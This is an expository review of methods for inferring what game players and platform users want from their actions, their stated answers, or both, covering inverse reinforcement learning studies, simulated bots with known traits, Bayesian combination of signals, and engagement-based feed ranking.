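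The researchers tested their model by predicting which zone players would be in next. It was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 45.9% for a version that cared only about advancement and 31.0% for a classifier trained to copy players' moves. When they randomly changed the weights a little, accuracy fell to 52.5%. So the combination of motives helped to predict play. They do not report the accuracy of always predicting that the player would stay where she was, so it is hard to say how good 56.5% is.

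Wang and colleagues did not ask players what they wanted, but they point out that their results agree with common knowledge about the game. For example, priests, who mostly heal and help others, gave more weight to relationships, and warriors gave more to advancement. But a priest may join groups because her character is weak alone, not because she values company more. Guild members also gave more weight to relationships than other players did, but this is to be expected because the researchers defined the relationship reward as time spent in a guild.

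The weight on advancement rose sharply around November 2008, when an expansion raised the highest level from 70 to 80. Players may have become keener to advance, but those already at level 70, who couldn't advance before the expansion, may have wanted to all along.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't easily separate intentions from poor play. Some players spent hundreds of hours on solo quests but gained levels slowly. They may have enjoyed the quests, or they may not have known a faster way to advance. A later version of *Beyond Winning and Losing* relaxed the assumption that players always make the choice that maximises a single weighted total across their motives. It used Pareto optimality, under which a choice is reasonable unless another is at least as good for every motive and better for at least one. This accommodates more kinds of behaviour, but a solo quest could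 still be either a reasonable choice by a player who likes it or a mistake by one who plays badly.

### Goals in interactive fiction

In *Exploring Apprenticeship Learning for Player Modelling in Interactive Narratives*, Rivera-Villicana, Zambetta and colleagues (2019) used 36 recordings of 23 people playing part of *Anchorhead*, a text-based horror story in which the player explores a town to uncover a family's secret. Players can't see most of the story in advance, so they keep changing their goals as they find new places and objects.

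The researchers inferred rewards with the noisy-choice rule and used them to generate new play. They tried three values of β and had the program plan between one and four steps ahead. When the program learned from all the recordings together, it could not reach an ending because the recordings were too varied. The researchers then grouped the recordings by the ending players had reached, or by traits such as persistence and a preference for exploring.

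To check the results, the researchers compared the plot points in the generated play with those that real players had found. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of plot points found by both divided by the number found by either. The average was 0.60 for the easier of the two endings and 0.23 for the harder one. These figures measure how closely the program reproduced the course of the story. The researchers did not check the inferred rewards against what players said they had been trying to do.

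The best match came with a β of 0.1, the lowest value tested. This was taken as a sign that people play imperfectly, but combining data from different people can produce the same result. If half a group always explores and the other half always fights, the group chooses each action half the time. A single β fitted to all of them would be close to zero, even though every player knew exactly what she wanted.

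The comparisons between types of player are also hard to interpret. Players who liked exploring and players with little gaming experience had identical results on every statistic, to three decimal places. Experienced players and players who were not persistent also had results identical to each other. The groups in each pair probably contained the same recordings. If so, the program could not have separated a taste for exploring from a lack of experience.

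## Tests on artificial players whose goals are known

Researchers often infer preferences from play because they distrust questionnaires, but they usually check those inferences with a questionnaire. Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond Asking* that this is potentially circular. If Ines's answers are too unreliable for a designer to learn what she wants, they are also too unreliable for checking whether a program's inference is correct. Machado's study had this problem, since even a perfect classifier's results would not match the answers of players who were wrong about themselves.

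*Parameter recovery* tests an inference method on artificial players whose goals are known. A researcher writes a program that plays the game, sets its goals as numbers, and gives the inference method only the record of its play. The researcher then checks whether the method recovers those numbers. Morris and colleagues tested their procedure this way before applying it to people's choices of homes and films.

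The numbers have to govern how the program plays, though. The leaders in *Civilization IV* also had preferences in the game's files, but special-purpose code influenced their play more.

### Early artificial players

In *Generative Agents for Player Decision Modeling in Games*, Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues built five artificial players for a small dungeon game with monsters, treasure and healing potions. All five gained half a point for reaching the exit. One had no other goal. The other four each had one more reward or penalty: a point for every monster killed, a point for every treasure, a point lost for dying, or a hundredth of a point lost for every move.

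To compare people with these players, the researchers took every move that 38 people made over ten levels and checked what each artificial player would have done in the same position. The closest match agreed with people on 60% to 70% of moves on average, compared with 43% for a program that moved at random. The treasure collector was the closest match in 299 of 380 cases. This may mean that most people wanted treasure, but the researchers did not ask them. They suggest that some people may have collected it to win a prize for whoever "did best", which the instructions did not define.

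The artificial players also showed that a level's design can make players with different goals behave alike. On several levels, the player with no extra goal, the one penalised for moving and the one penalised for dying all took the shortest path to the exit. The treasure collector killed 48 of the 80 monsters, almost as many as the monster killer's 54, because monsters guarded much of the treasure. Anyone who counted only kills could easily have confused the two, although the treasure collector picked up 49 treasures and the monster killer 9.

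In *Can we infer player behavior tendencies from a player's decision-making data?*, Shergadwala, Teng and Seif El-Nasr (2021) tested whether they could recover the known settings of simulated players in *BoomTown*, a game about mining gold on a rocky map. The players decided whether to move and in which direction. One player gave nearby rock a weight of 0.30, and the other, who avoided rock, gave it 0.80. From 5,000 simulated samples of each player's decisions, the researchers estimated the weights at 0.28 and 0.78. Other settings were harder to recover. The second player had a threshold of 20 for how much rock affected its decision to move, but the estimate was 38, with a plausible range from 1 to 73.

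The inference method used the same formula that had generated the choices, and only the numbers in it were unknown. The test therefore shows that 5,000 samples are enough to find some of those numbers if the formula is right, but it can't show that the formula describes how people play.

### A shooting game with four known traits

Lu and colleagues set a harder test, in which the inference method has no information about how the artificial players make decisions. In their game, the player flies a ship over a scrolling battlefield and dodges bullets while the ship fires automatically at enemies. Destroyed enemies drop orbs, which the player collects by flying close to them. The player also has a few missiles and can make the ship briefly invulnerable.

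The researchers gave each artificial player, or bot, four traits between 0 and 1.

| Trait | What the number controls | Behaviour that should change |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging | Mainly the time between decisions, from 420 milliseconds down to 80 | Hits per minute under fire |
| Collecting | How often the bot is willing to go after items | Share of orbs picked up |
| Aggression | How often it is willing to go after enemies | How far forward it flies |
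| Ability use | Chance of using an ability when there is a good opportunity | Uses per minute |

Dodging is a skill, while the other three are closer to preferences. A bot with a collecting trait of 0.7 draws a random number between 0 and 1 every two seconds and can chase items whenever the number is below 0.7. It also takes greater risks to reach them than a bot with a lower value.

Before treating a trait as ground truth, the researchers checked that it affected play as intended. They ran bots at six values of each trait, five times per value. As the trait rose, the behaviour in the last column had to change steadily, while the behaviours meant for the other three traits could not change much. The researchers also merged neighbouring values that did not produce distinguishable play. All four traits passed, though some allowed finer distinctions than others. Tokugawa's science preference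 in *Civilization IV* might well have failed these checks, since his high value did not make him good at science.

This test also makes the later task easier, because it includes only traits that show up clearly in a simple statistic, and people's traits may not.

Even traits that pass when tested separately can be hard to tell apart when all four vary at once. Lu and colleagues ran 300 sessions with random traits and paired each session with the one most similar to it in play. The paired bots' ability-use traits differed 51% as much as those of two random bots, and their collecting traits differed 82% as much. So two bots could play almost identically yet have very different collecting traits.

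### Reading the records

The researchers recorded each session as text that lists the opportunities a player took and those she passed up. In one human player's record, five orbs appeared within ten seconds and the player picked up two. The player passed up another orb while the ship was invulnerable, so danger was probably not the reason. A log of only the items collected would look the same whether the player had ignored an orb or never seen one.

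A language model, GPT-5.6-sol, then estimated the four traits from the text. Its instructions explained the game and how to score each trait. They also included about 100 examples of play statistics with the correct traits, and the two most similar sessions with their correct answers. For comparison, the researchers used 210 sessions with known traits to train a regression, a statistical formula that predicts each trait from 17 measures of play. They also tried simple rules that used one measure per trait.

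They tested all the methods on 90 other sessions and scored each one by rank correlation. The score is 1 if a method puts the bots in exactly the right order and near 0 if its order is no better than chance.

| Trait | Simple rule | Trained regression | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Collecting | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Aggression | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Ability use | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
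| Average | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The language model came fairly close to the regression, but nearly all of its advantage over the simple rules was on aggression. It did slightly worse than the rule on collecting, though with 90 sessions the difference could be due to chance.

The regression's average of 0.77 shows that the sessions contained more information than the language model extracted. The model missed some of it because its text gave only rough categories for measures that the regression received as exact numbers. Nobody could train a similar regression on people, because the training requires players whose true traits are known.

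Like an ordinary correlation, a rank correlation does not show whether the estimates are the right size. A designer needs estimates of the right size to tell whether Ines would rather fight or flee, but not to find the most aggressive players.

### Players need a chance to show what they want

Collecting was the hardest trait for the trained regression and the language model because of the level's design. Orbs appeared when enemies died, so a bot that rarely fought had few orbs to collect or ignore. Lu and colleagues built another level that offered items to every bot, however little it fought. On that level, the language model's rank correlation for collecting rose from 0.43 to 0.92, and every other method they tried scored at least 0.84. The 0.92 comes from only 30 sessions, but chance would very rarely produce so large a difference.

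Players' preferences are harder to tell apart when they have few opportunities to act on them. Suppose Ines picks up 70% of the orbs she is offered and Tomas picks up 30%. If each is offered two, Tomas will collect at least as many as Ines 35% of the time. If each is offered 20, that will happen only 0.6% of the time. Even a complete list of the options players were offered can't make up for there being too few. Before the expansion, *World of Warcraft* players already at the highest level had the same lack of opportunities.

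Adding opportunities can also change what a researcher measures. For example, a player who collects orbs as trophies from her kills may ignore orbs that appear without a kill.

To test how much the list of options helps, Lu and colleagues also removed information about opportunities from the records of 300 sessions. The rank correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.59 for ability use and only from 0.39 to 0.35 for collecting, stayed at 0.61 for dodging, and rose from 0.50 to 0.55 for aggression.

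The researchers conclude that removing the options harms exactly those traits that depend on opportunity, but the evidence is clear only for ability use. Collecting's correlation fell by less than aggression's rose, even though the researchers elsewhere count aggression among the traits that depend on opportunity. With 300 sessions, chance typically moves a single correlation by about 0.05, although using the same sessions both times makes the comparison more precise. Collecting may have changed so little because most of these bots had few orbs to pass up, so there was little information to remove.

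### The pilot with twelve people

The researchers then used the estimates to build levels of suitable difficulty for five bots ranging from novice to expert. Four bots survived levels built from the language model's estimates, and four survived levels built from their true traits. None survived levels built from the wrong profile, and three survived when the researchers simply made the game easier. Each bot played each kind of level only once, so the language model's levels did better than the easier game by a single run.

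Twelve people also took part in a pilot. They played a standard level and answered eight questions about their style, such as whether they try to get every item that appears. Each then played two new levels, one built from the language model's reading of their play and one from their answers, without knowing which was which. The language model scored the records of these sessions on the four traits, and the researchers averaged the scores. Compared with the standard level, the average was higher for all 12 people on the level built from their play, but on the level built from their answers it rose for some and fell for others.

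If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 12 would rise by chance in only one of 4,096 such studies. The small number of people is therefore a lesser weakness than the score itself, which does not measure whether a level suits the player. It combines dodging, collecting, aggression and ability use, so someone who likes to hang back and ignore items would get a low score on a level she loved.

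The levels could also have raised the scores. The program that built them added regular opportunities to use abilities, and riskier items for players rated as keen collectors. It also made levels easier for people with low dodging scores. If the language model rated people's dodging lower than they did, the levels based on behaviour would have been easier, and people might have looked more skilful on them. The language model was instructed to allow for the amount of danger, but nobody knows how well it did so for people.

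The same method also supplied the profile and judged the result, so if it consistently mistook one kind of play for another, the mistake could affect both. The original circularity remains, but with a language model instead of the questionnaire.

The pilot therefore does not show that the behaviour-based levels reflected a better understanding of the players or made them happier. Lu and colleagues could have asked players which level they liked better. This would not have been circular, because a player can be a good judge of what she enjoyed even if she describes her style badly.

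### Language models told what to value

Language models fall between bots and people because a researcher can tell them what to value but can't directly set their goals. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three language models instructions that described 23 sets of preferences. For example, they instructed the models to do whatever was best for the environment, or to care equally about their own payoff and other people's.

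The models then played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy they knew. In the first, players could contribute tokens to a public good, which cost the contributor but usually raised the two players' total earnings. In the second, both risked losing money if their contributions fell below a threshold. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could run out. Choices also changed an environmental score, separate from the money.

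The researchers described each model's preferences with a formula:

value = *m* × [(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff] − *q* × gap between payoffs + *e* × environmental score

Here *m*, *q* and *e* are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's payoff. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 1, and a negative *q* means the player likes inequality. If *m* and *e* are both 0.5 and *a* is 0, she will give up one token for any environmental gain of more than one unit.

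To avoid mistaking errors for preferences, Abels and colleagues also estimated how consistently each model chose the better options, how far ahead it planned, and how often it repeated its last move or chose at random. Behaviour alone can't separate a player's preferences from their errors, so the method assumes a particular form for both. The researchers acknowledge that other ways of separating the two may also fit the behaviour.

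They also gave the models 15 tests made up of one-off choices, such as dividing money with another person. These tests are closer to the dictator game than to a questionnaire. The table shows how strongly the estimated preferences correlated with the instructions.

| Source of the estimate | Correlation with the instructions |
|---|---|
| Game with a threshold | 0.92 |
| Public goods game | 0.89 |
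| Shared resource game | 0.87 |
| One-off choices | 0.83 |

These correlations are high partly because many of the instructions were extreme. The method was much worse at distinguishing moderate preferences. When the instructions implied a weight on money of one third, the average estimate from the games was 0.47, and when they implied one half, it was 0.48.

Some games also revealed certain preferences poorly. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the threshold game but only 0.42 in the shared resource game. This may be because taking less of the resource can both help the environment and increase a player's earnings, which makes the two goals hard to tell apart.

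The instructions are also a less certain ground truth than a bot's settings, because a language model may not follow them. Abels and colleagues predicted new choices better when they let the preferences differ from the instructions. This suggests that the models acted on somewhat different priorities, though a mistake in the assumed formula could have the same effect.

When the models were given no instructions, the two kinds of test gave different results. In the one-off choices, the models valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff. The difference persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it. The researchers had no known preferences to compare the estimates with, so they could not establish that either was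 wrong. The models may have had different priorities in the two settings.

Asking language models about themselves is not enough to establish their preferences. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared 25 models' self-ratings with the advice they gave in everyday dilemmas. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. A rating at the midpoint need not mean recommending the impulsive option in half of the dilemmas, but the ratings also often failed to predict which models were more impulsive than others.

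### From bots to people

If a method can't recover a bot's goals when those goals never change, there is little reason to trust it with people. Success on bots is weaker evidence than failure, partly because bots can differ from each other more than people do. In the shooting game, the slowest bots took about twice as long to react as the average person, and the fastest reacted more quickly than any human could. The language model's correlation of 0.69 would fall to about 0.30 if people's dodging varied only a third as much as the bots' and the model's errors stayed the same size.

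The language model also learned from examples of bots that made decisions the same way as the bots in the test. Lu and colleagues wrote a second family of bots that choose their actions differently, but left a full test across the two families for later. If the estimates stayed accurate across both families, they would be more likely to be accurate for people, who don't follow either set of rules.

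People can also expose mistakes in the list of options. For the pilot, the researchers had to tell the language model not to count a player as declining to fire a missile when the player had none left. Without that instruction, someone who had eagerly fired every missile might have seemed reluctant to use them.

The bots' goals are also much simpler than people's. A bot's collecting trait is little more than the share of the time it is willing to chase items, so a method that recovers the trait has estimated how often the bot chases them. The estimate would be the same whether Ines chased orbs because she liked them, because she thought they would help her win, or out of habit.

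Researchers could run a similar test on people by paying some players for each orb and others for each enemy destroyed. They would then know what each player was paid to do, though some players might still care more about the fight than the money.

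## Using answers and actions together

Players' answers and actions are both unreliable signs of what they want, but often for different reasons. For example, a player who wants to explore may be stopped by a locked gate but can still tick "explore" on a questionnaire. Researchers can therefore learn more from answers and actions together than from either alone, as long as they have a fair idea of how reliable each one is.

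He can combine them with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, answer) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(answer | goal)

The left side is the probability that a player has a certain goal, given what she did and said. P(goal) is how likely that goal seemed beforehand. The last two terms are the probabilities that someone with that goal would act as she did and answer as she did. The researcher multiplies the three numbers for each possible goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

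### Five choices and one answer

Suppose half of players want to explore and the other half want to fight. When a researcher asks, 70% name their true goal. At each fork in the road, players take the path that suits their goal 60% of the time. Ines says she plays to explore, but she takes the path to a fight at four of the first five forks.

A player who wants to fight would make those five choices with a probability of 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 0.0518, and would say "explore" with a probability of 0.3. For a player who wants to explore, the figures are 0.4⁴ × 0.6, or 0.0154, and 0.7. Multiplying gives

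fight: 0.5 × 0.0518 × 0.3 = 0.0078

explore: 0.5 × 0.0154 × 0.7 = 0.0054

Fighting accounts for 0.0078 of a total of 0.0132, so there is a 59% chance that it is her goal. Based on her choices alone, the chance would have been 77%. Her answer makes the researcher less sure, but he still thinks fighting is probably her goal.

If he wrongly believes that players' answers are right 95% of the time, he will put the chance at only 15% and conclude that Ines is an explorer. In this example, an answer that is right 70% of the time counts for about as much as two choices, and one that is right 95% of the time counts for about seven.

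The formula also assumes that errors in answers are independent of errors in actions. Suppose that one player in five has friends who love fighting. Whatever these players want, they fight at 80% of forks to keep up with their friends, and always say that they play to fight. Everyone else behaves as before. If Ines now says "fight", a researcher who ignores the influence of friends will be 89% sure that fighting is her goal, while one who allows for it will be only 69% sure. The second researcher would have been 67% sure from her choices alone, so her answer adds almost nothing. If she says "explore", allowing for friends doesn't change the result, because a player following them would have said "fight".

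| Evidence, in addition to four fights at five forks | Chance that Ines wants to fight |
|---|---|
| No answer | 77% |
| "Explore", from answers that are right 70% of the time | 59% |
| "Explore", if the researcher wrongly assumes 95% | 15% |
| "Fight", with independent errors | 89% |
| "Fight", if friends can cause both errors | 69% |

### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a general form of this calculation in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They write about robots that have to learn what people want, and treat everything a person does or says as a choice from a set of options. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that she would rather it stand still than do whatever it was about to do.

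To use a signal, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done or said. It also needs a *grounding function*, which translates each option into behaviour. The sentence "Avoid the rug" has no reward of its own, so the grounding function links it to all the routes that avoid the rug, and its value is the average reward of those routes. The noisy-choice rule then gives the probability that the person would pick that option. For several signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

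P(signals | reward) = ∏ᵢ [exp(βᵢ × reward of the option chosen) / sum of exp(βᵢ × reward) over all the options]

Each signal *i* has its own β, so a careful answer can count for more than a hurried move. As in the example with Ines, the multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent once the reward is known. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same form for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections.

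On this view, a questionnaire has a choice set too. If the only boxes are "explore" and "fight", a player who mainly wants to follow the story may tick "explore" because it is closer to what she wants. If there is also a box for the story, ticking "explore" is better evidence that a player wants to explore.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies a model of this kind to a small puzzle game. A human character and a robot work together to reach one of four gems, and the human may start with a request such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The model multiplies the probability of the request by the probability of each move. The researchers showed 20 of these scenes to 120 people and asked which gems the pair might be trying to reach. The model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.96, and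 both the model and the participants settled on a goal sooner when they had the request as well as the moves.

The researchers wrote the request to fit the moves, though, so it was never mistaken. The result shows that the model's inferences from the evidence are much like people's, but not how well the model works when a player misdescribes her goal.

An answer can also settle questions that no amount of play would. For example, asking Ines how many coins she would pay to explore might show whether she has a strong preference or is just a careful player. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two data sources together narrow down the reward more than either does alone whenever each rules out possibilities that the other leaves open. It adds that most sources from a single environment seem to leave much the same possibilities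 open, and suggests combining data from several environments.

### How much to trust each source

The 70% in the example has to be estimated. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately for each kind of feedback by giving people known goals and measuring how closely their feedback matched those goals. Seven people steered a character around a map with slippery controls and also said which of two recorded routes was better. Estimating β improved what the program learned from their steering. It made little difference for the comparisons, which people got nearly all right.

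The researchers also found that trusting a source too much does more harm than trusting it too little. If a person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under her true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the program soon rules out that goal. If she makes no mistakes, her true goal remains among the best explanations even when β is too low. In simulations with very inconsistent people, comparisons revealed more than demonstrations. If Ines is clumsy, asking which of two recorded sessions she would rather have played may therefore tell a researcher more than watching her play for another hour.

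Questionnaires are harder to calibrate this way. A player paid to collect orbs can easily report that goal, but her report doesn't show how well she knows the goals she sets herself. Researchers could use Falk and colleagues' estimates of self-knowledge as a rough figure, although those estimates count consistent mistakes as knowledge.

Multiplying can produce great confidence in a wrong conclusion even when the reliability figures are good. If Ines says "explore" but fights at 40 of 50 forks, the formula gives odds of about 82,000 to 1 that she wants to fight. But a locked gate that the researcher doesn't know about could explain all 40 fights.

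*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) recommends becoming less certain when two sources conflict like this, because at least one of the researcher's assumptions must be wrong. In one example, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones.

| Price | Duration | Best if |
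|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours | an hour matters one ninth as much as a dollar, as her purchases suggest |
| $2 | 5 hours | an hour matters as much as a dollar |
| $6 | 2 hours | an hour matters twice as much as a dollar |
| $9 | 1 hour | an hour matters nine times as much as a dollar, as she says |

An assistant that gave Alice's words and purchases equal weight might book the $2 flight, which neither supports. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant treat all four flights as possible and ask her before it pays. When her words and purchases agree, the assistant can act without asking. This spares her many questions but offers little protection if both are misleading in the same way.

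### Finding the cause of a disagreement

If Ines says "explore" but then fights, a researcher who can change the game can test each possible reason for the mismatch, as well as asking her again.

| Possible cause | What the researcher can try | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| No opportunity | Offer a level with the gates open | She explores as soon as she can |
| Low skill | Make the land beyond the gates less dangerous | She explores once she can survive there |
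| False belief | Ask what she expects to get from the captain, then tell her the truth | She expected a map, and now leaves captains alone |
| Changed goal | Repeat the question during play | Her answer changes, and her play changes with it |
| A question about something else | Show her recordings and ask which ones she would call exploring | She picks scenes that the log counts as fighting |
| Poor self-knowledge | Show her a prediction based on her log, ask whether it is right, then let her play | She rejects the prediction, and it comes true |

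When a player's answers and actions disagree, opportunity and skill are good explanations to test first, because the tests don't depend on what the player says. Lu and colleagues' extra level, which offered items to every bot, shows how much a missing opportunity can hide. Poor self-knowledge should come last, because other causes can produce the same mismatch. For example, a player might reject a prediction that she will fight, then have to fight because a gate is locked.

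The experiments can mislead if they change what the player wants. A safer map may attract someone who never cared about exploring but finds the safer version a pleasant way to relax. Comparing a version that makes both paths easier with one that makes only the exploring path easier would help to show whether the player already wanted to explore or was drawn in by the change.

When a player may have false beliefs, a researcher can also estimate the player's goals and beliefs together. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) does this for an agent looking for a key that may be in one of several boxes. The program lists every combination of a goal and an initial belief, then calculates how well each explains the agent's moves. Similarly, if Ines beats the captain, searches him and then walks past the next three, she was probably looking for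 the map.

People may also use a word to mean something different from what the researcher measures. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in a chatbot's responses with how they rated 29,347 responses. People who said an attribute mattered to them favoured chatbots that other users considered strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on the researchers' text measures of it. A researcher who used only the text measures would have concluded that people didn't know what they wanted.

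Evidence that people misjudge their own preferences needs the same care. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, although it had almost no effect on their choices. The effort a task required had the strongest effect, with a correlation of 0.60. But people ranked the two almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. Looking back on the whole task, 66% of people mentioned urgency, but only 20% of the reasons they gave at the time did, which is a clearer sign of a problem. This difference is a reason to ask Ines about each fork when she reaches it.

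### When both are accurate

Suppose the researcher has ruled out all six causes. Ines says, after some thought, that she wants to spend her evenings exploring. She also knows she will spend this evening fighting, and she does. Her answer and the log are both accurate, and no further measurement will show whether her goal is exploring or fighting.

One argument for following a player's choices is that she has to live with the results, whereas an answer has no consequences for her. Choosing also saves people from putting their wishes into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people communicated their preferences to an AI agent either by writing instructions or by making choices. Two choices had as much predictive value as the instructions. The advantage of choices was greatest among people who showed Allais-type patterns, in which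 changing a feature shared by two gambles changes which one a person prefers. People often picked the less accurate method for themselves.

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the difference to players' difficulty in writing down what they want. Their result is a good reason to collect choices when preferences are hard to describe. It applies less to Ines, who has described her preferences well but doesn't act on them.

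The argument for using what people say on reflection is that they often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away.

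For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 social media users aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When the researchers asked them to build a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. The study can't show how common this conflict is, because the researchers recruited only people who had it. People may also apply higher standards when choosing news for someone else than when choosing it for themselves.

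How researchers ask people about their preferences also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of people who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a standard one, while 29% preferred the standard feed. Among people who set their preferences by hand in a structured form, the split was 33% to 28%.

A third view is that people may have no settled preference until someone asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this view to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements of how the systems behave. It draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people build many preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher rating, and they respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10%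 death rate. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, but answers to unfamiliar or value-laden questions may mostly reflect how the researcher asked.

Researchers can word a question to encourage people to judge behaviour in the way a particular learning method assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that changed only the wording of the question people answered when comparing two pieces of behaviour. The method learned to behave nearly optimally more often with wording that matched its assumption than with a neutral question.

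Playing a game can shape a player's preferences, just as asking about them can. Suppose a game recommends fights to Ines every evening for a year, until she enjoys them and says so. Her answers and actions now agree, so the joint formula will assign a high probability to her preferring fights. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system that aims only to satisfy people's expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting their judgement from shaping what they want. To detect such an effect, a designer would need to give some players no recommendations and compare how their answers change with how other players' answers change.

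Whether answers or actions are the better guide depends on what the designer is trying to do. A designer who wants to predict how many people will be in the arena on Friday should use Ines's habits. A designer choosing which part of the game to show her has good reason to give more weight to what she says after thinking about it, because his choice will affect what she does next.

### Learning from engagement alone

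Many online platforms do the opposite and rank posts by how likely users are to engage with them. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this can go wrong, even if a platform's only goal is its users' well-being.

In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, there is a probability *q* that the reflective side still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the post hooks the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next one without deciding whether to stop. A post is worth *v* while the reflective side is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. On average,

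posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the posts the user wanted to see, and the second covers the ones she viewed because she couldn't stop. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective side stays away from the platform. The table shows what happens as posts become harder to resist, with *q* = 0.8, *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

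| Chance that a post hooks her (*p*) | Posts viewed per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Judged by the middle column alone, a platform appears to be improving until the user suddenly quits. The length of her visits doesn't show whether they are good for her. Her net benefit from viewing ten posts is 20 if she views them because her interest lasts longer (*q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0), but only 5 if she views them because they are hard to resist (*q* is 0.8 and *p* is about 0.83).

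A few answers could help the platform interpret its logs. If users say they wanted to view five posts but viewed 14, the platform can infer from the nine extra posts that *p* is 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys in this way because platforms have far fewer answers than clicks. They also warn against minimising regret alone, since people who never visit have nothing to regret, and posts that are hard to resist may also be worth more.

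The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones, so it can't be used to argue for that view. For anyone who accepts the view, though, the model shows that engagement is a poor guide to what the user really wants. The same problem arises in a strategy game when Ines keeps playing one more turn long after she meant to go to bed.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the difference on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

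Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. Users in the study liked the tweets it selected only slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranking also selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile towards the other political side (by 0.24). Learning from engagement therefore did worst on politics, where people may find it hard to ignore a post they would rather not see.

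The researchers also re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user had said about them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other. People may sincerely want a feed that agrees with them, so following their answers has drawbacks too. A larger pool of tweets might have included more civil posts from the other side, since the ranking algorithm had already picked about half of these 20.

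Milli and colleagues studied each user's feed at a single point in time. Northwestern University (2026) reports on a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed, which relied less on engagement, reduced users' exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

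### Preferences about what a machine should do

People's answers, like their actions, depend on their beliefs as well as their goals. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied this in people who were helping to train a self-driving car. Participants watched 15 pairs of simulated drives and chose the one they preferred from each pair. All the drives were legal, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error.

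Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers compared 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for the cautious drives than those who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one.

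Neither group differed clearly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. The crash may have made people more nervous about driving in general. The researchers point out that participants who saw the crash described the car's abilities less favourably, but that doesn't rule out a more general nervousness.

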